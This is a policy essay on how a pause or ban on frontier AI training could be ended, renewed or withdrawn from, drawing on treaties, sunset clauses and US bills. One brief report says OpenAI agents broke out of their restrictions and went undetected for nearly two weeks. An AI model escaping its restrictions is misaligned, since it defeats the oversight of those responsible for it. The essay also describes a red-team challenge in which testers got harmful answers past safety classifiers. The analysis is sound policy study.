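Which default is safer depends on how much another period of waiting reduces the benefit of a safe run. In the invented units used earlier, one period's delay reduces that benefit from 100 to 90, while a dangerous run does harm of 200. If the next decision will be the right one, continuing the pause through a deadlock is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 5%. But deadlock can recur, and if each period removes another 10, ten periods remove the whole benefit.

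This favours a pause that continues by default, with a guaranteed regular vote on whether to keep it. Such a guarantee is possible in American law. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, 30 senators can force a resolution against a new federal rule out of committee, and debate on it is limited to ten hours. A law imposing a pause could apply the same procedure to a motion to lift it, whatever majority the motion needed to pass, although the president could still veto the result.

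### Temporary measures that lasted

A measure that expires by default can still be extended. On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially, with 55.7% in favour and a majority in every canton. The government had opposed the moratorium, but used the time to fund a national research programme of about 30 projects on the benefits and risks of such crops.

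In 2010 the Swiss Parliament extended the moratorium on genetically modified crops by three years so that the research results would arrive before it expired. The researchers reported in 2012 that they had found no greater risk to health or the environment from these crops than from conventional ones. Parliament still extended the moratorium, which voters had approved for five years, to the end of 2017 and then to 2021, 2025 and 2030, for a total of 25 years.

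The evidence came on time, but nobody had said in advance what result would end the moratorium. The moratorium was also easier to extend than to start, because the original measure was a constitutional amendment, which needed a majority of both voters and cantons, while the extensions were ordinary laws. The extensions may still have been reasonable, since Swiss farmers had little to gain from the available crops, many of them liked being able to advertise their food as free of genetic modification, and new methods of gene editing raised new questions. A pause on AI training would cost much more, and the companies that wanted to end it would be far richer than the Swiss supporters of modified crops.

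The Swiss case also shows that the calculation above is wrong to treat each renewal as independent. A legislature that has already renewed a measure several times probably supports it. Suppose that half of all legislatures renew with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.65. The average probability is still 0.8, but the chance of surviving five renewals rises from 33% to 44%.

In the United States, the Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two a new expiry date. It renewed those two several times, but they lapsed in March 2020 because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on a new version. Canada's House of Commons let two police powers from the country's 2001 anti-terrorism law expire in 2007 by a vote of 159 to 124. Parliament brought them back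 in 2013.

Legal scholars disagree about what such sunset clauses achieve. Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that they suit newly discovered risks, because a legislature knows little when it first acts and can decide again with better information. John Finn, who studied anti-terrorism laws in *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010), was much less impressed by the reviews held when those laws came up for renewal. Rebecca Kysar, writing about American tax law in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), argued that each expiry date gives lobbyists a reason to pay for access and politicians a reason to keep the measure temporary. Colorado began setting expiry dates for government agencies in 1976, and most American states copied it within a few years, but several later dropped the practice because the reviews took a lot of time and led to the abolition of few important agencies.

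Finke adds two problems with a fixed end date that are particular to AI. If developers expect a pause to lapse, they can spend its last years buying chips and preparing data, and then restart with a very large training run. Everyone with an interest in the outcome also knows in advance when to apply pressure. He still thinks a fixed date is useful as a stopgap while somebody works out better conditions.

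A fixed expiry date does the most harm when it ends the measure that produces the information. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, another bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set up a federal programme to assess advanced AI systems, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress deadlocked over renewal, the government would have less evidence for its next decision.

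### Finke's four criteria

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, considers a treaty between the NATO countries and China that caps the computation in a training run, much as the MIRI draft does. He assumes that a few countries with less capacity stay outside, and that members comply mainly to protect their reputations because they cannot switch off each other's chips. The treaty can end gradually, with the cap rising each time the members satisfy a condition, since a high enough cap is equivalent to no treaty.

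He judges release conditions by four criteria. *Accuracy* is whether a condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy its wording and others try to keep the limits in place. *Verifiability* is whether all members can tell when it has been met. *Preservation of sovereignty* is whether each government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind. *Precedent* is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

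Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. For this ranking, he assumes that governments take the danger from AI about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from AI. Governments that fear a disaster will accept more intrusion to prevent it, and those that expect large gains want to know when they can safely collect them. His ratings follow.

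| Release condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events that justify one member's withdrawal | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
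| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A treaty with no release condition can still end if all its members consent, under the general law of treaties. Finke gives such a treaty a medium rating for accuracy because its members would presumably consent only if they thought the danger had passed. But the treaty might also stay in force long after the danger had passed if the members failed to agree.

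Finke does not turn the ratings into scores, but doing so shows how much the result depends on his ranking of the criteria. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, and the criteria carry weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points out of 30, followed by the absence of incidents with 21. A fixed time limit and no condition at all get 19 each. If all four criteria count equally, the fixed time limit comes first. A government that doubts whether anyone can measure safety accurately therefore has reasonable grounds to prefer a fixed time limit.

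### Asking the experts

Preparedness, in Finke's sense, covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI. One way to judge it is to ask a council of experts. They might estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next 25 years, with the treaty and without it, and the treaty would end once it no longer made a substantial difference. (Finke's paper puts this test the wrong way round, evidently by mistake.)

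The governments might not accept the answer, since they may care more than the council does about unemployment, for example, or be willing to take greater risks. The result also depends on what counts as agreement. In the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so 62% gave less. If the condition were that most experts put the chance below 10%, they would have met it before any pause began, but if it required nine in ten to do so, they would have been far from meeting it and might remain so for decades.

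Whoever chooses the experts can therefore largely choose the result. Developers employ many of the people who know most about frontier models. A government can also appoint optimists if it wants to resume training, or pessimists if it wants to keep its rivals from training. Fixing the question the experts will answer, the majority required and the method of appointment before the pause starts would limit this, because nobody would yet know which answer would suit them.

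The best-known proposal for a release condition is in a statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and also "strong public buy-in". Both conditions have to hold, so opponents of release can block it by preventing either one. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding in a given year, independently of the other, there would be only a 25% chance that both held that year.

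The statement was meant to win support rather than to serve as a law, and its vagueness helped people with quite different ideas of consensus sign it. A legislator could not copy it unchanged, because "strong public buy-in" might mean a referendum, an act of Congress or a series of opinion polls, and these could easily produce different results.

### Counting incidents and testing safety

A condition based on the absence of incidents would still require judgment, though it looks more objective. The AI Risk Repository, a database that Finke cites, lists 370 AI incidents for 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. At that rate no month would pass without one, so the condition would have to cover only serious incidents, and somebody would have to decide which were serious and whether AI had caused them. Finke's high rating for verifiability therefore seems generous.

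Both sides could also manipulate the count. Someone who wanted to keep the pause could cause an incident on purpose, as Finke points out, and a developer who wanted to end it could choose not to report one. Even an honest developer may not notice an incident. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out of their restrictions.

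The more basic problem is that a quiet period under a cap mainly shows that the models below the cap are safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next generation of models would be dangerous. If it would be, existing models have a 50% chance of causing a serious incident in a given year, and if not, a 30% chance. After a year with no incident, the chance that the next generation is dangerous is

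(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.15

so the quiet year has reduced it only from 20% to 15%. A serious incident would raise it to 29%. Incidents are therefore more useful as a reason to delay a planned release than as the condition for it.

Conditions based on safety research test for the danger more directly. Finke describes three kinds but does not recommend any as it stands or treat any as sufficient alone. The most demanding is a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements. Researchers would extract the algorithms that a model has learned and check them against a formal specification. Many AI developers treat this as intractable for the systems they build. If they are right, a pause that could end only with such a proof would amount to a permanent ban.

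The second kind is a full account of the concepts, or features, that a model uses to produce its outputs. Most researchers who study the inner workings of models look for such features, but they have no agreed test to show that they have found them all. A developer could present a long list of features, and a sceptical inspector could still object that it might be incomplete.

The third kind has the clearest test. In the *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) experiment, testers who could win money spent about 3,000 hours in total trying to get harmful answers from a protected model. Many got answers to some of the ten forbidden questions, but none found a way to make it answer all ten. When the developers then opened the challenge to the public, several people found ways to get answers to all ten within five days.

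A release condition might require that a capable model produce no harmful output in such a test. Drafters would have to set the test's length and the prize money, and almost any model would pass if the testers were weak. Even if nobody finds a failure in 3,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about one failure every 1,000 hours, by standard statistics. At that rate, a model that people used for a million hours a day would fail 1,000 times a day, even if its users tried no harder than the testers to make it fail. The test also gives little information about whether a model might pursue goals of its own, because it covers misuse by people.

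Any of these conditions works better if meeting it loosens the restrictions only a little. If passing a test tripled the cap instead of ending the treaty, members could see how models behaved at the new level before going further, and a mistaken pass would do less damage.

### Does the MIRI draft have an exit plan?

It is disputed whether the MIRI draft says how its limits would end. Finke takes three conditions for ending them from Scher and colleagues: an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a global AI project that proceeds cautiously under international monitoring. So the charge that MIRI wants to stop AI forever is wrong, at least about its stated aim.

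These conditions describe when the limits should end, but meeting them would not lift the limits automatically. The cap would rise only if the Technical Body proposed a higher one and neither the United States nor China vetoed it. The draft has no procedure for deciding when the conditions have been met. Either government could say that the consensus was not yet established, and nobody could overrule it. If both governments wanted to resume, they could raise the cap without meeting any of the conditions.

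Finke thinks the global project could make development safer by removing the race between companies, but it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and might become powerful compared with any single member. If the treaty could end only once a particular country had joined the project, that country could keep the treaty in force by staying out.

### A moratorium that ends by legislation

American bills would end pauses in other ways. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, but not training runs in existing ones. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips.

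The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that ensured a list of aims and expressly ended the moratorium. The aims go well beyond safety. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centres would have to create union jobs without raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies, and affected communities would need the power to reject them.

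Some of these conditions could never be met if taken literally, because no law can ensure that AI displaces nobody. But the bill does not assign an agency or court to decide whether a new law achieves the aims. And because one Congress cannot bind the next, a later one could repeal the moratorium without having done anything about electricity bills. The list is therefore a political commitment, and in practice the moratorium would end when Congress votes to end it.

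Anyone who can block a bill could prolong the moratorium, including a committee, 41 senators or a president backed by a third of either chamber. The sponsors presumably intend this, because it gives the industry a reason to support the laws the sponsors want.

The bill would not produce much evidence about whether to resume. It requires quarterly reports from the Secretary of Energy on 11 subjects, including water use, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but none covers the abilities or behaviour of AI models. Its findings quote the October 2025 superintelligence statement, but its terms for ending the moratorium mention neither scientific consensus nor public support. The bill also restricts exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. This restriction has no end date, so it would continue after the moratorium unless Congress repealed it separately.

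### A pause that waits for a department

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closer to setting a true release condition. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. According to The Standard, the House bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that had not yet been released.

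Congress would not need to vote again. The permanent ban on superintelligence would remain, and other advanced systems would move from a pause to continuing regulation. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before deploying it. They would also need a federal charter, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, and would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities.

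The condition is easier to check than scientific consensus, but it concerns the department rather than the technology. The pause could end without any progress in making AI safe if the department had staff and rules, and vacancies could prolong it after researchers had solved the main problems. Large agencies nearly always have some vacancies, so "fully staffed" is a demanding standard. The sponsors' earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, called only for an agency that was "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models, which would be a better condition.

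Several people could prolong the pause. The president would appoint the secretary who runs the department, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, and could fail to nominate one. The Senate could refuse to confirm the nominee, Congress could withhold money for staff, and the secretary could put off making rules. After Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, Republican senators who wanted to change the agency refused to confirm any director, and it did not have a confirmed one until July 2013. Obstruction weakened that regulator, but under the AI bill it would keep the industry closed, so the senators with a reason to obstruct would be those who wanted the pause to last.

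The secretary could also end the pause early by hiring quickly and writing weak rules. This is a serious possibility under the present administration, whose Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, as The Standard notes. The secretary would also adjust the 10²⁵ threshold every year. If the adjustments can include raising it, the secretary could release most systems from the pause without meeting either condition.

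These problems have fairly simple remedies. The bill could require a stated number of qualified evaluators instead of full staffing, and specify the minimum that the rules must cover. If the president had not nominated a secretary within a few months, an acting official could start work. The board of scientific experts that the bill already creates is the adviser best placed to judge whether the rules are adequate, and the pause could last until the board had publicly reported on them. Foreign developers are a harder problem. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause does not depend on reaching them, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to the pause for that reason.

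### Leaving the conditions for later

Finke recommends imposing the limits first and working out the release conditions while they are in force. He compares this with the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to do research before they knew what cuts to make. Because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned, he would not wait for the research before imposing limits. Members of the AI agreement would also learn how safety research fares under the limits, which should help them set sensible conditions.

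Finke's proposed treaty would last five years. During that time, its members would set up an organisation to propose release conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The conditions would need the members' approval, because Finke worries that an organisation deciding alone might be too lax or too strict. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or terminate it. Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

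The weak point is again the default, which is that the treaty ends if the members agree on neither conditions nor an extension. A government that wants to resume training therefore has no reason to accept any conditions, since it can wait for the fifth year and refuse everything. If an extension required the consent of all 32 NATO countries and China, and each independently had a 95% chance of consenting, the chance of an extension would be 18%. Finke suggests the treaty might instead name a smaller group whose agreement is enough. With only the United States and China in that group, the chance would be 90%, but either could still end the treaty alone.

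Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay in place if either the United States or China refuses to agree, whereas under Finke's plan they end. In both cases, the government that prefers the default outcome has little reason to negotiate.

A fallback between the two would give both governments a reason to negotiate. For example, the treaty could provide that if the members had not agreed on conditions by the fifth year, the cap would rise slowly on a published schedule, with each step depending on a safety test written into the original text. A government in a hurry would find this too slow and a cautious one too fast, so each could gain by agreeing on something better. The schedule would also have to account for better training methods. If these continued to cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a cap fixed for the first five years would in effect have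 loosened by a factor of 243.

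## Leaving an agreement: withdrawal rights and notice periods

A government that wants to resume training may not have to wait for a treaty's members to agree on a release condition. Most treaties let a member leave on its own, usually by sending the others a letter of two or three paragraphs and waiting out a notice period. The United States or China could leave a cap on training runs this way, even if the cap took years to negotiate, and it would achieve little unless both stayed in.

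### Why states want a way out

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes a trade-off in giving states a right to leave. Before a treaty exists, the right works as insurance, so more states join and they may accept stricter commitments. Once the treaty is in force, members are tempted to use it whenever compliance becomes burdensome, and the others put less effort into complying if they expect departures.

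The length of the notice period can determine whether a state joins. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that a cap on training will hold worldwide and a 20% chance that a country outside the treaty will start to overtake its own country. In invented units, it gains 20 if the cap holds, and loses 10 for each month it remains bound if the other country starts to overtake. With four months' notice, joining is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40 = 8. With 12 months' notice, joining is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 120 = −8, so the government stays out. It would accept any notice period shorter than eight months.

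Notice periods also protect a government from other members leaving suddenly. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that a fairly long wait can encourage states to join for this reason. A government will therefore want a short period if it fears states outside the agreement and a long one if it mainly distrusts its fellow members.

The possibility of exit may also affect how strict a treaty should be. In the model from *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), the degree of cooperation affects how likely a country is to leave, so the best treaty requires less than full cooperation. A moderate cap that both superpowers keep might therefore do more good than a strict one that either soon abandons.

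*Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found withdrawal clauses in 70% of a random sample of international agreements. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, no fixed duration and no escape clause (a clause that lets a member suspend some obligations without leaving). *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) reports that Koremenos also found longer notice periods in treaties that members have a strong incentive to cheat on. A cap on training runs would also give members a strong incentive to cheat.

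States seldom use withdrawal clauses. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, and only 3.5% of the treaties concluded in that period had lost a member. These figures are a poor guide to an AI treaty, because they include governments withdrawing from obsolete labour conventions. Withdrawals by nuclear powers and would-be nuclear powers are more relevant.

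### Treaties without an exit clause

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the default rules for withdrawal. Under Article 54, a state can leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, then under Article 56 a state cannot leave without the others' consent unless it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must then give at least 12 months' notice.

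Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, the parties must not have foreseen the change, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. Finke thinks the most likely example for an AI treaty is an outside state gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. But negotiators would certainly discuss that possibility, which would make it hard to call unforeseen. Courts apply the article strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to leave a 1977 treaty on building dams on the Danube.

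Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach by one party to a two-party treaty lets the other end or suspend it. In a larger treaty, the remaining members can end or suspend it if they all agree, and a state that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the breaching state.

Omitting a withdrawal clause does not stop a determined state from leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 although the Charter has no such clause. It returned the following year, and everyone agreed to treat its departure as a temporary absence. Helfer finds that states have left and rejoined other organisations in the same way, and doubts that barring withdrawal is the best way to promote cooperation. Indonesia's absence did little harm to the United Nations, but a state that left an AI training agreement for a year would have enough time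 to train a dangerous model.

### The extraordinary events clause

Arms control treaties usually allow withdrawal but require a reason. Since the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, the standard clause has let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires three months' notice and a statement to the UN Security Council. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty required six months' notice. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months, and a party that is at war when the notice period ends stays bound until the war is over.

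The departing state alone judges whether the events are extraordinary, threaten its supreme interests and relate to the treaty. The clause therefore requires a government to explain its withdrawal publicly but does little to limit when it can leave.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection of sites where it suspected undeclared plutonium work. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave, and on 11 June, one day before the notice took effect, it suspended the withdrawal after talks with the United States.

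In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with effect from the next day. It claimed to have served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. Many members never accepted this, and the United States still treats North Korea as a party that is violating the treaty. The dispute had little practical effect. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Security Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718. North Korea has tested five more since.

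The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect, so an AI treaty should add that a state that does this must serve a full new notice period if it later decides to leave. It is harder to stop a state from keeping what it gained through violations while it was a member. North Korea ran its reactor and extracted plutonium while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it kept both when it left. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) notes that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before its withdrawal took effect, but that responsibility did not make North Korea give up the plutonium.

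### Two American withdrawals

The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave Russia notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, arguing that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear threats. Two days later, builders started work on silos for interceptor missiles at Fort Greely in Alaska, where crews had begun clearing the site before Bush gave notice.

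Russia's immediate response was mild. It declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty on nuclear warheads that had never taken effect, but it had already agreed to a new treaty on warheads that May. The longer-term harm is debatable. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal, though Russia might have built some of them anyway.

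The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014. In February 2019 it gave six months' notice of withdrawal and, citing Russia's breach, suspended its own obligations at the same time. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a land-based cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles first, but announced in August 2025 that it no longer considered itself bound by that promise.

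In both American cases, the notice period delayed the forbidden activity but did not prevent preparations for it. Both treaties ended when the United States left, because each depended on two powers. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which examines withdrawals between 1815 and 2014, finds that one member's exit does not generally end an international organisation. But an AI treaty with a hundred members might still collapse, as the INF Treaty did, if the United States or China left.

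### Twelve months and no chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty copies the extraordinary events clause, requires 12 months' notice, and adds a condition with no close precedent. In the annotated version on the website If Anyone Builds It, a departing state must spend the year helping inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must transfer all its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to approved recipients abroad, or permanently disable them.

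Suppose the United States gives notice on 1 January 2030. For the next year it remains subject to inspections and to the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and it gives up its large clusters one after another. From 1 January 2031 it may legally train any model, but it has only groups of chips below the limit for covered clusters, equivalent to 16 H100s. One such group would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The remaining members would refuse to export more chips, and new chip factories take years to build.

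The remaining members could also use force against a state that leaves. The draft lets them take what it calls protective actions against any state, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. These actions start with sanctions and visa bans, and can extend to sabotage, seizing chips and destroying data centres.

On paper, the departing state can build nothing dangerous before its withdrawal takes effect and very little afterwards. This depends on the state dismantling its own industry, which a government is unlikely to do if it is leaving in order to train. It could expel the inspectors on the first day. The year of warning could then shrink to about 12 days, the time it would need to reach a hundred times the cap with 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and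 that penalties did not stop North Korea. Threatening to bomb data centres in the United States or China would also be far more dangerous than threatening a small country.

Some stronger measures would not need the leaver's cooperation, though the draft includes none of them. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that permanently shut down the chips. Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or members could put their main data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. A shutdown switch would also let either government cripple the other's ordinary AI services in an unrelated crisis, so each would want strong guarantees before accepting one.

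The condition may also discourage states from joining if they think they might later want to leave. Under the withdrawal article, a member that leaves loses its chips, whereas a country that never joined would keep its chips unless other countries acted against it. The draft partly offsets this by letting members keep using their chips for existing AI services under supervision.

### Four months to stay ahead

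Finke worries instead that an outside country that was well behind could get enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begin to build a data centre for them. He thinks members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, and the fastest completed construction of any frontier data centre took about four. He therefore recommends four months' notice. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed.

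If a member notices the construction after one month and gives notice at once, the two periods work out as follows.

| Notice period | Outsider builds in 4 months | Outsider builds in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Outsider can start training 1 month before the member | Member can start 7 months before the outsider |
| 12 months | Outsider can start 9 months before the member | Outsider can start 1 month before the member |

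Even four months is slightly too long if the outsider matches the record, because detection takes time. Four months is longer than necessary if members can monitor chips worldwide and anticipate the construction. Finke acknowledges that better monitoring or faster building would change the appropriate notice period.

His treaty does not require a departing state to dismantle anything. During the four months, the state could therefore build a complete data centre at record speed, collect data and test its methods in runs below the cap. It could then start a very large run on its first day outside the treaty.

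In Finke's scenario, the other members cannot switch off the departing state's chips. They can threaten sanctions, offer to raise the cap for everyone, or give notice themselves. If they give notice a week after the first state, they are free a week after it, so leaving first gains it only a week. This discourages opportunism, but it also means one notice could end the whole treaty within four months.

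Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up. He points to the controversial withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty, and to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships and barred withdrawal for about 14 years. But after that, one country's notice was enough to end the treaty for everyone. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934, and the limits ended in December 1936. Japanese engineers had started designing the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the permitted size, while the limits were still in force, and construction began less than a year after they ended.

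Omitting the clause is less risky in Finke's plan than in a permanent treaty, because his expires after five years unless the members agree to continue. A fixed duration partly replaces a right to leave. The typical agreement in Koremenos's sample has a fixed duration, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book.

The two proposals disagree mainly about what members should do when an outsider starts to catch up. Finke wants them to be free to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues want them to stop the outsider, because they think superintelligence would be just as deadly if a member built it first. If they are right, a quick exit makes matters worse, but if the main danger is that a hostile state gains an advantage, a member that has to wait 12 months and give up its chips loses to that state.

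A compromise would tie the notice period to the reason for leaving. A member could leave after four months if inspectors confirmed that a non-member was building a site capable of exceeding the cap, and after 12 months otherwise. A government then couldn't get the shorter period by calling an unrelated event extraordinary, but inspectors might not be able to enter the non-member's country to check.

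### Leaving without the Senate

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, but has no rule for ending one. In practice, presidents have ended treaties alone. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who has the power. In 2002, a federal court also dismissed a suit by 32 members of the House over withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

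A large majority for joining a treaty is therefore little protection against later withdrawal. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, and in each case a single president later withdrew the United States. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) argues more broadly that treaties that began with overwhelming consensus have often proved fragile, while those that began in bitter disagreement have often lasted. Two treaties cannot establish that pattern, but they show that an initial supermajority does not bind the president in office 30 years later.

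Other countries give their legislatures more control. In 2017 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed an act of Parliament to give notice of leaving the European Union. A South African court ruled the same year that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliamentary approval, and the government revoked its notice. China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to end treaties, though the Communist Party's leaders would in practice decide.

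A treaty can delay a president who wants to leave by forbidding withdrawal in its first years. The Paris Agreement on climate change bars members from giving notice for three years after it takes effect, and withdrawal then takes another year (Huikuri, 2023). Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, only the one-year wait applied. A similar restriction in an AI treaty would keep the United States in past one presidential election, but it would also bind members if an outsider caught up during those years.

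Congress has tried to restrict presidents' power to withdraw from treaties. A law passed in December 2023 forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has ruled on it. A milder law required the government to warn Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights. The first Trump administration ignored that requirement in 2020, and the Justice Department called it unconstitutional.

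It would be safer to put the cap into an ordinary American law as well. A president who left the treaty could not repeal that law, so American companies would remain bound by it until Congress changed it. The president could still decline to enforce the law.

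## Making a permanent ban hard to reverse

A law that repeats a treaty's cap can stay in force after a president leaves the treaty, but a Congress that wants training to resume can repeal it. A ban on superintelligence meant to last for generations has to be designed to withstand many such Congresses. If each two-year Congress has a 10% chance of repealing the ban, the ban has a 35% chance of surviving for 20 years and a 7% chance of surviving for 50. If a stricter rule for repeal cuts that chance to 2% per Congress, those figures rise to 82% and 60%. Opponents may need to win only once, because a later Congress could restore the ban but could not undo a catastrophe.

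### Ordinary laws, and laws about repealing them

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act calls its prohibition permanent, but another act of Congress could repeal it. In Britain, a majority in the House of Commons would be enough to repeal such a ban, since the House of Lords can usually delay a bill for only about a year.

A ban can also go unenforced without being repealed. US federal law still prohibited cannabis after many states had legalised it for medical use, but from December 2014 Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop those states' programmes. A government that disliked a ban on AI training could similarly refuse to fund its inspectors.

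The next step up is a law that only a supermajority can repeal. This rarely works if the supermajority rule is in an ordinary law. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required two thirds of all MPs to vote for an early election. In autumn 2019 Boris Johnson asked the Commons for an election three times and failed each time. The day after the third attempt, the Commons passed a short bill to hold the election anyway, which needed only a simple majority. A supermajority rule has to be in a text that the legislature cannot change alone, such as a constitution or a treaty.

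### The whaling moratorium

Since it was founded, the International Whaling Commission, which now has 89 member governments, has needed a three-quarters majority to change its Schedule, a binding list of catch limits, seasons and sanctuaries. The *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law, 1946) sets this threshold and lets a simple majority take most decisions. Both majorities are calculated from the members voting, excluding abstentions.

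At first this threshold protected the whalers. A United Nations conference called for a ten-year whaling moratorium in 1972, but in 1980 even a ban on hunting sperm whales failed, with 14 votes for and six against, as NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt* reported. Two years later, with 13 more countries taking part, a moratorium on all commercial whaling received 25 votes, one more than it needed, with seven against and five abstentions, according to a hearing record from the U.S. Congress (1982).

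| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Share in favour | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Ban on hunting sperm whales | 14 | 6 | 70% | 75% |
| 1982 | Moratorium on commercial whaling | 25 | 7 | 78% | 75% |
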